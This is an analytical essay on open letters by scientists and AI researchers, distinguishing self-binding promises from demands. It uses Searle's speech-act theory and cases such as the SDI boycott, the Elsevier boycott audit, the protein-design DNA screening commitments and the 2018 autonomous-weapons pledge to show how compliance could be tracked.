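# Promises and Demands in AI Researchers' Open Letters, and Which Can Be Held to a Track Record

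## Promises and demands in an open letter, and what a track record needs

An open letter is a statement that a group of people sign and publish, usually hoping to change what a government or company does. AI researchers, and more recently staff at AI companies, have signed many of them, on autonomous weapons, the pace of AI development and the risk of human extinction. In some, the signatories make promises about their own conduct, and in others they ask someone else to act. Years later, readers can check very different things about the two kinds of letter.

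The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits its signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A signatory who later took a job designing such weapons has broken that promise. The Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on "all AI labs" to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. This is a demand, so neither a signatory who did nothing further nor a lab that carried on training has broken a promise.

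In a self-binding pledge, the signatories of an open letter commit to doing or not doing something themselves. In a petition, they ask someone else to act, and the addressee is the government, company or other body that would have to act. A track record is a public, checkable account of whether people later did what a letter promised or asked for, and who did it.

### Promising, asking and asserting

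John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts speech acts by their purpose. Promises are "commissives", which commit the speaker to a future action. Requests, orders and pleas are "directives", or attempts to get the hearer to do something. Assertions, which Searle classes as "representatives", commit the speaker to something being the case. His rough test for an assertion is whether it can be called literally true or false, which rules out a request like "please close the door".

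For a track record, the useful part of Searle's account is direction of fit, which is whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to be changed to match the words. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical, but they have different purposes, which becomes clear when there is a mistake. If the detective wrote "bacon" and the man actually took pork chops, the detective can correct his list by changing the word. If the man was supposed to buy bacon and took pork chops, changing the shopping list won't correct the mistake, because he still has the wrong item. Assertions are like the detective's list. Promises and requests are like the shopping list, because someone has to act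 to make the world match the words, the speaker in the case of a promise and the hearer in the case of a request.

A demand does not by itself obligate the hearer in the way a promise obligates the speaker. Searle considered whether requests do put the hearer under an obligation, which would let him group them with promises, but he reports that he could not make the analysis work. So a company that ignores a petition may be acting badly because of the risks it is running, but the petition alone did not give it a duty to comply. The word "breach" applies only to promises, and means an act by a signatory that the wording of the signatory's own promise rules out.

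Stronger verbs make no difference here. Searle treats "suggest" and "insist" as the same act at different strengths, and a private who asks a general to clean up the room has, he notes, made at most a request. Researchers who "demand" a law are in the same position. They also cannot make what Searle calls a declaration, in which saying something makes it so, as with "you're fired", because declarations nearly always require an institution and a speaker who holds an office in it. A legislature can ban a weapon by enacting the ban, while several thousand professors can ask it to do so or promise something themselves.

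### Classifying sentence by sentence

Searle ends by noting that people often do several of these things in one utterance, and an open letter contains many utterances. Within a few lines, the 2018 weapons text asserts that autonomous weapons differ from nuclear ones, calls on governments to pass laws, makes the promise, and asks technology companies to join in. Each sentence needs its own classification, because labeling the whole document a "pledge" leaves out the call on governments.

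Telling a promise from a demand takes judgement, since grammar does not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. In open letters, the hard cases tend to be sentences with "should".

The best-known of those is the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The word "should" could be read as a request, but it is addressed to everyone and gives no one a specific task. The executives could keep building larger models without contradicting it.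 A critic might have a point in calling that hypocrisy, but could not show that they had broken a promise, because they had made none. The statement is good evidence that in May 2023 these people were willing to say publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, but it contains no commitment that could be checked later.

### Five questions

For any promise or demand, an outsider who wants a track record needs answers to five questions.

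1. Who must act?
2. What must they do, or refuse to do?
3. By when?
4. Can outsiders see whether it happened?
5. Would it have happened anyway?

Each signatory of an open letter makes its promises individually, so an outsider needs the signatories' names, not just their number, to check those promises against their careers. A demand on "governments" or "all AI labs" identifies who should act only loosely, and each lab can wait for the others.

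Some promises specify the act they rule out much more clearly than others. A promise not to take money from a particular office names a clear act. A promise not to "support" a technology is vaguer, because support might mean financing it, teaching the students who go on to build it, or voting for a party that buys it, and reasonable people will disagree about which of these the promise rules out.

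Promises to refrain from something usually have no end date, so a track record can show at best that a signatory has not broken one so far. An undated demand can never be said to have failed, because the law that researchers asked for may still be passed later. Some pledges are conditional, taking effect or lapsing only if a stated condition is met, so an outsider has to check the condition before judging whether the signatory kept the pledge.

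The pause letter says the pause should be "public and verifiable". Refusals are harder to observe, because keeping one produces no visible event. A breach may leave evidence, such as a contract, a job title, or an acknowledgment of a funder in a paper. Outsiders therefore have to infer good faith from the absence of such evidence, and the reliability of that inference depends on how thoroughly they searched.

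The last question, whether a promise or demand changed what anyone did, is the hardest to answer. A vegetarian who pledges never to eat veal will keep the pledge, but this shows almost nothing about the pledge's effect. Likewise, if a company slows its training because it has run short of chips, the people who signed a letter asking it to slow down deserve no credit.

Direction of fit determines whose record is being checked. A promise commits the signatories to act, so checking it shows which of them kept their word. Checking a demand produces a record of the addressee, since the signatories did their part when they signed. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the weapons pledge, it spoke of "concrete action" after years of voicing concerns. That is partly fair, because making a promise is an action, but on launch day the signatories did not yet have a record of keeping it.

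A signature on a demand is some evidence, though indirect, of what a person wanted at the time. On Searle's account, a directive expresses a want, just as a promise expresses an intention, even when the speaker is insincere. If a signatory later works hard for the opposite, she may never have wanted it much, or she may have changed her mind, which she was free to do. Some signatories also run one of the companies that the letter addresses. If such a company ignores the demand, the failure belongs in the company's record and the signature makes it embarrassing for the person in charge, but she has not broken a promise, because she signed only a demand.

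### Göttingen in 1957 and the Star Wars boycott

Physicists had written letters of both sorts decades earlier. On 12 April 1957 eighteen German nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, published the Göttingen declaration against plans to arm the new West German army with tactical nuclear weapons. The University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"* reports that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had portrayed such weapons as "especially harmless" a week before. The declaration said that "none of the undersigned would be ready in any way to take part" in producing, testing or using atomic weapons, in the English version given in the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Göttingen Declaration* (1957). In 1985 American scientists made a similar refusal over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's research programme for a shield against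 nuclear missiles. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds"; *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints the full text. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. John Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* later put the total at nearly 7,000.

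The German sentence is a weaker promise than its reputation suggests. Read strictly, it reports a state of mind, and Searle excludes "intend" from the verbs that commit a speaker. A week after the event, The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) found only "a hint" that the scientists would refuse to work on a German bomb. The University of Göttingen's account says they refused outright. That seems the better reading, because if one of the eighteen had joined a bomb project in 1960, he could hardly have defended himself by saying he had only described how he felt in April 1957.

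The signatories' demand of the government is softer still. In the translation printed as the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they "believe" that a small country like Germany does best to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily. This is worded as an assertion, but the Max Planck Society's *Scientists unite for peace* treats it as an appeal to the federal government, surely rightly. It is doubtful that any of the signatories had to give anything up by refusing. The quarrel was over equipping an army, which a government can do with weapons made abroad, so the eighteen may never have been offered any weapons work to refuse.

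The American texts were less open to interpretation. Physics Today reported in July 1985 that a postdoc, David Wright, and a graduate student, Lisbeth Gronlund, had begun circulating their text at Cornell in mid-June. Kogut and Michael Weissman started the drive at the University of Illinois. The magazine called the document a petition, and part of it is, since the signatories encourage others to join them and hope to persuade the public and Congress. Much of the rest is assertion, for instance that a defence reliable enough to protect the American population was not technically feasible. But the operative sentence is a promise, and both of its verbs describe actions that can be checked. In Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), eight members of Berkeley's computer science division made a similar promise and named the office whose money they would not take.

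The promise specified who had to act and what they had to refuse, but it had no end date. Outsiders could check more easily whether signatories had accepted grants than whether they had solicited them, because accepting a grant leaves a contract, whereas soliciting one may leave only a rejected proposal in the funder's files. In the spring of 1986, Physics Today and the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported the number of signatures but not how much money signatories had turned down.

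Robert Krinsky, writing in Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988), reports that SDI funding to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then fell to $101.3 million in 1987, in constant 1982 dollars. The pledge had done little to stop the programme, but the rise is not evidence that anyone broke it, because every signatory could have kept the promise while other people took the money. The SDI office told the Los Angeles Times that early in 1986 alone, researchers had sent in 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals, of which it could fund a tenth. Officials had every reason to play down the boycott, but Gronlund herself conceded that many scientists were still willing to do the work. With ten proposals for every grant, the signatories' absence might have lowered the quality of the proposals without leaving any money unspent.

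James Ionson, the office's chief scientist, made a more damaging claim, that the vast majority of signatories worked in fields with no bearing on SDI. If he was right, most of them gave up nothing by refusing its money. A little evidence supports him. Physics Today reported that by the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, while the drive was making less headway among the university's engineers. But Thomsen lists computer systems and targeting software among the programme's lines of research, so the Berkeley computer scientists could have sought its funding. Kogut also told reporters that 57% of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments had signed, and some of them almost certainly had something to offer a missile-defence programme.

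The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of the case for teaching research ethics, raises the same doubt about the students. It asks whether it is misleading for a beginning graduate student to forswear SDI money when an adviser's grant already pays for the research and the student would not be applying for funds for years. More than two in five of the signatories in May 1986 were graduate students. The Society also observes that people who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. They signed to tell Congress something, and how much weight Congress should have given it depends on how many of them were giving something up, which nobody seems to have established.

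Scientists in industrial and national laboratories typically had little control over where their money came from, Physics Today explained, so for some of them taking the pledge might have amounted to promising to resign. A group of them instead wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which urged Congress to keep SDI to the scale of exploratory research. The letter doesn't commit its signatories to anything at work, and a survey from the same spring shows that one could have guessed little about their conduct from their opinions. For the survey, a polling firm hired by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, telephoned 549 physicists picked at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, so a physicist could consistently sign against the programme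 and take its research money.

Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, signed both documents. An outsider would have had to look at his grants to see whether he kept the pledge, and at the federal budget to see what came of the letter to Congress.

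## Two promises about specific acts: the 2018 journal boycott and the 2024 protein-design commitments

In April 2018 machine-learning researchers made a promise much like the one American physicists had made about SDI money. The signatories pledged not to submit papers to Nature Machine Intelligence, review papers for it or edit it. Springer Nature planned to launch the journal the following January and charge readers for access.

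The 2018 boycott covered one journal and three acts (submitting, reviewing and editing), so it ought to be easy to check. In 2024, a group of protein designers promised to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. That promise is about as precise, but outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the signatories keep it.

### The boycott of Nature Machine Intelligence

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, posted the statement on a Saturday. By Tuesday morning 2,160 people had signed, according to Retraction Watch, a site that covers retractions and other problems in scientific publishing. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018) reproduces part of a Science article that reported about 3,000 signatories by 15 May, mostly academic computer scientists.

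Dietterich had been through a similar dispute at the journal Machine Learning, where he was executive director in the 1990s. Its editorial board resigned in 2001 to found a free rival, the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The new journal charged neither readers nor authors, and by 2018 most of the field's main outlets worked the same way. Dietterich told Retraction Watch that he was thinking of students and academics whose universities cannot afford subscriptions, or the fees that some journals charge authors to make a paper free to read. He said the boycott would succeed if Springer Nature either made its new journal free or decided that there was no viable business in machine learning.

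A commenter on the Retraction Watch article listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Ian Goodfellow among the signatories. The first three later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) reported that industry researchers had signed alongside academics.

The signatories objected to author fees as well as subscriptions, and they said they would welcome new journals that charged nobody. But they promised only to stay away from one journal. Christoph Lippert, a signatory who ran a genomics lab in Berlin, said in Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) that he regularly submitted papers to Nature itself. Nature also charged subscriptions, but Lippert could keep submitting there without breaking his promise.

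Researchers gave up very little by refusing in 2018, because the journal had no reputation yet. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, worried that this would change, since Nature has an outsized influence on career decisions in other fields. Hinton did not share this worry. If Roy was right, the promise would become harder to keep as the journal's reputation grew, especially for young researchers looking for jobs.

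The journal did well. It opened on schedule in January 2019 and still publishes monthly. LetPub, an editing company that compiles journal statistics, reports that it publishes about 150 articles a year, 28% of them free to read on publication. Journal Metrics, which uses open citation data, gives it a 2026 score of 21.1 citations per recent paper. Authors can now pay to make their articles free to read, which is some movement towards openness, but the signatories had also objected to author fees. Neither of Dietterich's two outcomes happened.

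Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint server arXiv, had called the boycott principled but doubted that anyone could run free journals well, because quality control takes paid labour. The journal has succeeded, but that is little evidence of whether the signatories kept their word, because it publishes only about 150 articles a year in a large field, and non-signatories could have written all of them.

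### Submitting, reviewing and editing

The three acts differ greatly in how visible they are. A submission becomes public only if the journal accepts the paper and publishes it under the authors' names. Springer Nature described the journal as selective, so the journal presumably rejects many submissions, and a signatory whose paper was rejected would have broken the promise without any outsider knowing.

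Outsiders can rarely tell who reviews for a journal, because journals usually keep reviewers' names confidential. Some print the names of those who consent, but a reviewer who is breaking a public promise has a good reason to refuse.

The promise not to edit should be the easiest part to check, since journals publish their editors' names. But according to Researcher.Life's *Aims and Scope of Nature Machine Intelligence*, full-time professional editors make all the editorial decisions at this journal, so an academic could break that part of the promise more or less only by taking a staff job at Springer Nature.

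That leaves authorship, and even there the verb "submit" is ambiguous. Usually one author uploads the manuscript, so a signatory who was fifth of nine authors might claim that he had not submitted anything, though he will normally have agreed to the submission. Invited pieces are also a doubtful case. For the journal's fifth anniversary, its editors asked recent contributors of commentaries for their thoughts on the field and published the answers as Ferruz, Zitnik, Oudeyer and others' *Anniversary AI reflections* (2024). Nothing indicates that any of these contributors had signed the pledge. If one had, the pledge's wording would not settle whether answering the editors' questions counted as submitting, though the purpose of the boycott suggests that it did.

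Nobody seems to have checked the 3,000 names against the journal's bylines. An audit of an older, larger promise of the same kind gives a good idea of what such a check can and cannot find.

### The audit of the Elsevier boycott

In January 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in a blog post that he had been quietly refusing to work with the publisher Elsevier for years because of its prices and because it sold journals in large bundles. He suggested a website where others could declare the same, and Tyler Neylon, a graduate student at New York University, built one called the Cost of Knowledge. Gowers explained in Times Higher Education's *Occupy publishing* that people find it easier to consider acting against a publisher if they know many others are doing it too. By then 4,370 academics had signed, 869 of them mathematicians.

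Signatories' promises varied. *Mathematicians Take a Stand* (Arnold and Cohn, 2012) explains that each person chose whether to refuse to publish in Elsevier's journals, to referee for them or to do editorial work. An auditor therefore has to know which activities each person pledged to refuse. Someone who declined only to referee could still publish with Elsevier without breaking the promise.

Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), three psychologists at the University of Leuven, checked whether signatories kept their promise not to publish. *On the Cost of Knowledge* reports that nearly 16,000 people had signed after roughly four years, and that over 80% of them had made this promise. The study covered only that promise and about 500 signatories each in chemistry and psychology. The researchers tried to list each person's publications using Google Scholar, Elsevier's own database ScienceDirect,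 networking sites such as ResearchGate and LinkedIn, and personal or laboratory websites. Neylon supplied the signing dates. Most Elsevier articles from recent years give the date on which the journal received the manuscript, so the researchers could compare the two dates.

They could not identify 21% of the signatories in the sample, and they found no publications since signing for another 19%. A further 23% had published with Elsevier after signing, and 37% had published only elsewhere. The figure people quote, 38%, is the 23% divided by the 60% known to have published since signing.

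Heyman, Moors and Storms themselves thought 38% "too pessimistic" as a measure of broken promises. Some signatories may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal they published in. Cell and Neuron, for example, came from a publisher that Elsevier had taken over. Some Elsevier journals are entirely free to read, and a boycotter could reasonably think that publishing in those did not break the promise. A few signatories wrote when they signed that they might not always choose the journal.

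Other features of the method lower the number. The audit missed every paper that Elsevier's journals had rejected or were still considering. Where the dates were unclear, the three gave signatories the benefit of the doubt, even when it was "fairly obvious" that they had abandoned the promise. The audit also covered only four years of a promise with no end date, so a person who first published with Elsevier in year six would have counted in 2016 as having kept it.

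### How the rate depends on who is counted

If the sample was exactly 1,000 people, 500 from each field, then 210 were unidentifiable, 190 had published nothing, 230 had published with Elsevier and 370 had published only elsewhere. The breach rate depends on whether the 230 are divided by the whole sample, by the people who could be identified, or by only those who had published.

A signatory who has published nothing has literally kept the promise, so it makes sense to keep the 190 such signatories in the denominator when counting how many broke their word. But including them overstates how well the promise held up when tested, because a person with no paper to place had no occasion to break it. The 210 unidentified people are a separate problem because they may have left research or may be publishing under slightly different names.

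In both fields, the first and last authors tend to decide where a paper goes. Heyman, Moors and Storms found that signatories were middle authors in 46% of cases in psychology and 65% in chemistry. They also found Elsevier papers by 17% of the psychologists and 29% of the chemists, which is 85 and 145 people in the imagined sample. If each of them had exactly one such paper, and the shares held, about 46 psychologists and 51 chemists would have been sole, first or last author, for a total of 97 people who probably had a real say in the choice of journal. The true number may well be higher, because someone with several Elsevier papers had several chances to hold one of those positions.

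| How the auditor counts | Breaches | People counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories, assuming every unidentified person broke the promise | 440 | 1,000 | 44% |
| Only those who published something | 230 | 600 | 38% |
| Everyone identified, including those who published nothing | 230 | 790 | 29% |
| All signatories | 230 | 1,000 | 23% |
| Those who published something, with middle authorship not treated as a breach | 97 | 600 | 16% |

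*No Deal* (Fraser, Hobert and colleagues, 2021), a study of German universities that lost access to Elsevier's journals, misreports the 38% as the share of "those who committed to not publish" who then did publish. The correct figure for that whole group is 23%.

The 38% figure is the best single measure in the table of whether people keep such promises, as long as it is quoted with its denominator. Excusing every middle author is too generous, because nobody has to join a project or put their name on its paper. The signatories promised not to publish, and a fifth author publishes a paper as much as a first author does. Still, middle authorship probably explains part of the gap between the two fields. Chemists were more often middle authors, so someone else more often chose where their papers were sent.

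Heyman, Moors and Storms compare the boycotter's position to a social dilemma. If most others refuse to publish with Elsevier, a signatory who keeps publishing there gets a better CV and still benefits from the publisher's reform. Each signatory gains by breaking the promise, whatever the others do. Gowers had wanted the public list of signatories for encouragement, but it showed only who had promised, not who was complying.

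### What a comparison group would add

To tell whether the pledge had any effect, one would need to compare the 38% breach rate with how often similar researchers who never signed published with Elsevier over the same years. If 60% of them did, signatories were more than a third less likely to do so. If 40% did, signing made almost no difference.

Nobody has published that comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. Fraser and colleagues found that Elsevier published about 21% of the articles with a German author between 2012 and 2020. If a researcher doesn't care about publishers, so that each paper has a 21% chance of appearing with Elsevier, the chance that at least one of *n* papers does so is 1 − 0.79ⁿ. That is 21% for one paper, 38% for two, 69% for five and 91% for ten.

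So the signatories who published were, as a group, about as likely to have published with Elsevier as researchers indifferent to the boycott who had each written two papers. Many chemists and psychologists write more than two papers in four years. If the signatories did too, they were avoiding Elsevier to some extent, even if many of them sometimes published there. The audit doesn't give the number of papers per person, so this is only suggestive. The comparison also relies on a German average across all fields. And authors return to the same few journals, which would lower the percentages expected for indifferent researchers with more papers.

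Counting anyone with a single Elsevier paper as a defector penalises productive people, and the defection rate can only rise over time. The share of each signatory's papers that went to Elsevier would be a better measure, especially if compared with the same person's share before 2012. Gowers, for example, had already stopped publishing with Elsevier, so the fact that he kept his public promise is no evidence that it changed his behaviour.

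Before-and-after comparisons can overstate the effect of an event. Elsevier's share of papers from the affected German institutions fell from 25.3% in 2015 to 20.6% in 2020, but only 2.7 points of that fall came in 2019 and 2020, after Elsevier cut off access in July 2018. The other two points or so came earlier, while negotiations were going on and many libraries had already let their contracts lapse, and some of that fall might have happened without any dispute. An auditor who compared signatories in 2011 with the same people in 2016 would need non-signatories from both years to rule out a similar drift.

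### Auditing the 2018 signatories

Checking the machine-learning boycott would be much easier. Heyman, Moors and Storms had to reconstruct about a thousand careers because Elsevier publishes so many journals. Nature Machine Intelligence is one journal, so an auditor can start from its contents page. At 150 articles a year, it has published around a thousand papers since January 2019. A script could quickly compare their authors with the 3,000 signatories and find every published breach by someone whose name matched.

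Matching the names would be the hard part. Many researchers share a name, and a good number of signatories will have changed employer since 2018, so their affiliation from that year may not identify them in 2026. A person would need to check each apparent match, and ideally the signatory could reply before publication, because a false accusation here is worse than a missed breach. Organisers can prevent many of these problems at the start. For example, the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories*, a list of 4,440 names for another academic statement, marks people whose email address the organisers have verified or who have an ORCID, a permanent identifier that many researchers attach to their papers.

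For each match, the auditor would then compare the date of signing with the date the journal received the paper. The publication date would be misleading because the median paper takes 255 days from submission to acceptance, according to Journal Metrics' figures for 2024 and 2025. The choice of date affects only people who signed late. The auditor would also record author position, separate research papers from invited commentary, and report each group separately, so that readers who disagree about what "submit" covers could make their own count.

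To calculate a rate, the auditor would need to know how many signatories were still publishing research that the journal might have accepted. Someone who moved into management at a technology company in 2019 would not count, just like the chemists who published nothing. A suitable comparison group would be researchers who published at the same machine-learning conferences in 2017 but did not sign. The journal takes so few papers that perhaps only a handful of these researchers have ever published in it, in which case even a perfect record for the signatories would prove little.

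None of this would show whether signatories had reviewed for the journal. The auditor could ask them, and some would answer honestly, but those who had broken the promise would be the least likely to reply.

### Protein designers and the DNA they buy

Protein design means using a computer, now usually with AI, to work out the structure of a new protein that will do some job, such as binding to a virus. To make the protein, a laboratory generally orders the DNA that encodes it from a DNA synthesis company. The same steps could help someone make a toxin. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on these risks, and the meeting led to a set of commitments.

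The organisers launched the commitments on 8 March 2024 with more than 90 signatories, as Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported. A week later there were 154, according to *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), an announcement from Rosetta Commons, the network of laboratories that develops the Rosetta protein-modelling software. The list under the commitments, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (2024), had 186 names by 24 April 2025. The signatories include Frances Arnold, who already had a Nobel Prize in chemistry, and David Baker, the Institute's director, who won one later in 2024.

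News reports described the protein-design commitments as a demand. Cosmic Log said researchers had signed "a call for the scientific community" to follow certain standards, and GeekWire, a technology news site, described a statement that "urges researchers" to take part in security measures around DNA. But the signatories wrote "we will" ten times. These are promises, and describing them as a call to others makes the signatories seem less accountable for keeping them.

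A second list, headed "Supporters", names people who endorsed the commitments but, unlike the signatories, did not agree to carry them out. It includes Yann LeCun, Emily Leproust of the synthetic DNA maker Twist Bioscience, and James Diggans of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body. A record of who kept the commitments should leave the supporters out.

Most of the ten promises are too broad to audit. The first is to refrain from research "likely to cause overall harm", and a scientist who has convinced herself that her project will do more good than harm can consider that promise kept. The eighth is to report concerning research practices, which people normally do in confidence. The seventh, to review the field's risks at regular meetings, leaves more public evidence, though the meetings are supposed to be secure.

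The third promise is the specific one. The signatories promise to order synthetic DNA "only from providers" that can show they follow the industry's standard screening practices. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* describes screening as checking each order for dangerous sequences and verifying that the customer is legitimate before shipping anything. The check happens at this stage because a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

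Each purchase is a specific act by an identifiable buyer, and an ordinary laboratory makes many a year. But the purchases are almost entirely private. The evidence consists of invoices held by the laboratory, its university and the supplier, none of which has any reason to publish them. Papers often name a supplier in their methods sections, but this covers only published work, and a laboratory that used two suppliers might mention only one.

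Suppliers' lists of their customers' papers are not much help either. Twist's website gives "Genes" as the product used in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a biosecurity policy report by Rivera, Hanke and colleagues. The report's abstract describes recommendations from a workshop and no laboratory work.

The promise is loosely worded in places. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signatories as scientists who lead research teams, but someone else in the team usually places the orders. The promise covers services bought from providers, so it is unclear whether it applies to a laboratory that synthesises DNA on its own machine. Each commitment also lists ways to carry it out. For the DNA promise, these include buying from companies that screen, as the promise already requires, "or by supporting policies that require such screening". A signatory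 who supported such policies but bought from a company that does not screen could cite that clause, though the defence would be weak because the promise is to buy "only" from those that do.

A general sentence adds that "each signatory should enact these commitments in ways that are appropriate for them". This is sensible for a group that includes university professors, company scientists and programmers who may never order DNA, but it also lets two signatories do different things and both claim to have complied.

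Even perfect compliance might not show that the promise changed much. The GEN letter's signatories write that many of the largest providers already screen and record their orders, so a laboratory that has always bought from one of them would keep the promise without changing anything. The promise could matter when a supplier that does not screen offers a lower price, but outsiders would not see that decision either.

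Follow-up since 2024 has consisted mostly of further meetings and proposals. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a public event in January 2025 where organisations including Rosetta Commons and the vaccine funder CEPI restated their support. A workshop followed the next day. These meetings are at least some evidence that the seventh promise is being kept. Rivera and colleagues then published the workshop's recommended actions for scientists, officials and funders, including work on DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences. Nobody appears to have asked the signatories whether they buy only screened DNA, or published a count of those who do.

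The fifth promise, to evaluate protein-design software for risks, has a partial outside record. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, lists what the makers of AI biology tools have publicly done about biosecurity. For AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, it records a statement on possible misuse, consultation with experts, evaluations for dangerous uses and community consultations. Two Google DeepMind scientists signed the commitments, but the repository's entries are for tools and organisations, so the company's entry does not show what either scientist did.

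Signatories could easily make their compliance with the DNA promise visible by naming their supplier in every paper and stating whether it screens, or by publishing a short declaration once a year. The commitments suggest that journals might require screening as a condition of publication, which would put a statement in each paper that an auditor could find. Making a false statement would be much riskier for a researcher than buying from a supplier that doesn't screen and not disclosing it.

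The GEN letter instead calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. So does Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security non-profit, who has urged US policymakers to set national standards. These are demands, and the public record will show whether governments meet them. Such a law would also put the duty on the companies that sell DNA, and a regulator could inspect their order books far more easily than anyone could inspect the purchases of 186 research groups.

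## The 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and what its signatories did later

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI and other powerful technologies, announced its pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at an international AI conference in Stockholm. The launch release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), reported signatures from over 160 companies and organisations and from 2,400 individuals in 90 countries. By August 2026, the pledge's web page showed 5,218 signatures.

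Most arguments about whether signatories have kept this promise are about the meaning of "support". It is harder to tell when a person has begun to support a weapon than when a laboratory has bought unscreened DNA, because the purchase leaves an invoice.

### How the promise is worded

The pledge begins with the opinion that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". The signatories argue on moral grounds that such a machine could kill people with nobody culpable for the deaths. They also argue on practical grounds that the weapons would destabilise every country and that a single group acting alone could start an arms race. A signatory who later changed their mind about these views would have contradicted themselves but not broken a promise.

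The signatories then "call upon governments and government leaders" to create strong international norms, regulations and laws against the weapons. Their own commitment comes after this demand, and they give the lack of laws as their reason: "These currently being absent, we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard". The promise is therefore a stopgap, and Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, described it that way at the launch when he praised AI leaders for "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect".

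It is less clear whether the promise ends once the laws exist. The phrase "These currently being absent" could be a condition, so that the pledge lapses when governments act, or it could just explain why the signatories felt they had to promise anything. The second reading seems better, since the promise has no "until" in it. But if governments agreed to a treaty that banned some autonomous weapons and permitted others, an engineer who signed in 2018 might argue that the law had replaced his promise and that he was free to work on the permitted ones.

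The field's two earlier letters on autonomous weapons only asked for a ban. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a worldwide ban on offensive autonomous weapons (The News International, *SpaceX enters Pentagon contest for AI-powered autonomous drone swarms*). In 2017, another letter asked the United Nations to prohibit their development, warning that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close" (quoted in Tangermann, *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*). Both letters were petitions, so signatories could not breach them by later building such weapons.

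Conn's release defines the weapons covered by the promise more precisely than the pledge does. A weapon counts if it can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision to use lethal force. The release excludes systems that only defend against other weapons, and the drones of 2018, because people controlled them. The signatories signed only the pledge, but the same organisation published both, so the release is good evidence of what the promise meant at the time.

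On that definition, a drone that finds a target by itself is allowed only if it waits for a soldier to approve the strike. An outsider looking at the drone could not tell whether the approval step had been switched off.

It is also unclear whether later signatories understood that they were making a promise. The page invites visitors to add their names "to express your support", which reads as a request for an endorsement. Someone who filled in the form in a hurry may not have noticed that the text above it committed them to refuse certain work for life.

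### What "support" covers and whom a signature binds

"Participate" is fairly clear. An engineer who writes targeting software for an autonomous weapon participates in its development, and so does her employer. "Support" must cover something more, or the signatories had no reason to add it. It might cover investing in the manufacturer or storing its data. In 2026 the question under debate was whether it covers selling a general-purpose AI model to a military that might use it in such a weapon.

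On a narrow reading, a company supports a weapon only if it intends its help for that weapon, so "support" adds almost nothing to "participate". On a broad reading, a company supports autonomous weapons if, in selling to a military that wants them, it gives up any say over whether its product ends up in one. The usual objection is that this would include firms that sell the military trucks and spreadsheets. The objection is fair, but a truck maker has little chance of setting conditions on how an army uses its trucks, whereas AI companies do write conditions of use. One of them, Anthropic, insisted on keeping its conditions in 2026 despite serious consequences for the company.

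An intermediate reading is that a company supports an autonomous weapon if it knows the buyer is using its product in one. This is probably closest to what an ordinary signatory thought he was promising, but a seller can escape it by arranging not to find out. Criminal lawyers call this wilful blindness. Courts often treat it as equivalent to knowing, and a fair reader of the pledge should too.

A person who signs the pledge commits herself but not her employer. An organisation that signs commits its own conduct, including the contracts it takes. University College London signed in 2018, for example, but its signature did not commit its professors as individuals. A subsidiary cannot commit its parent company, and a person's signature does not commit a company he founds later, although his decisions as head of that company are still his own conduct. The three best-documented cases, all from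 2025 and 2026, involve an owner, a subsidiary with its chief executive, and a senior employee.

### Elon Musk and the drone-swarm contest

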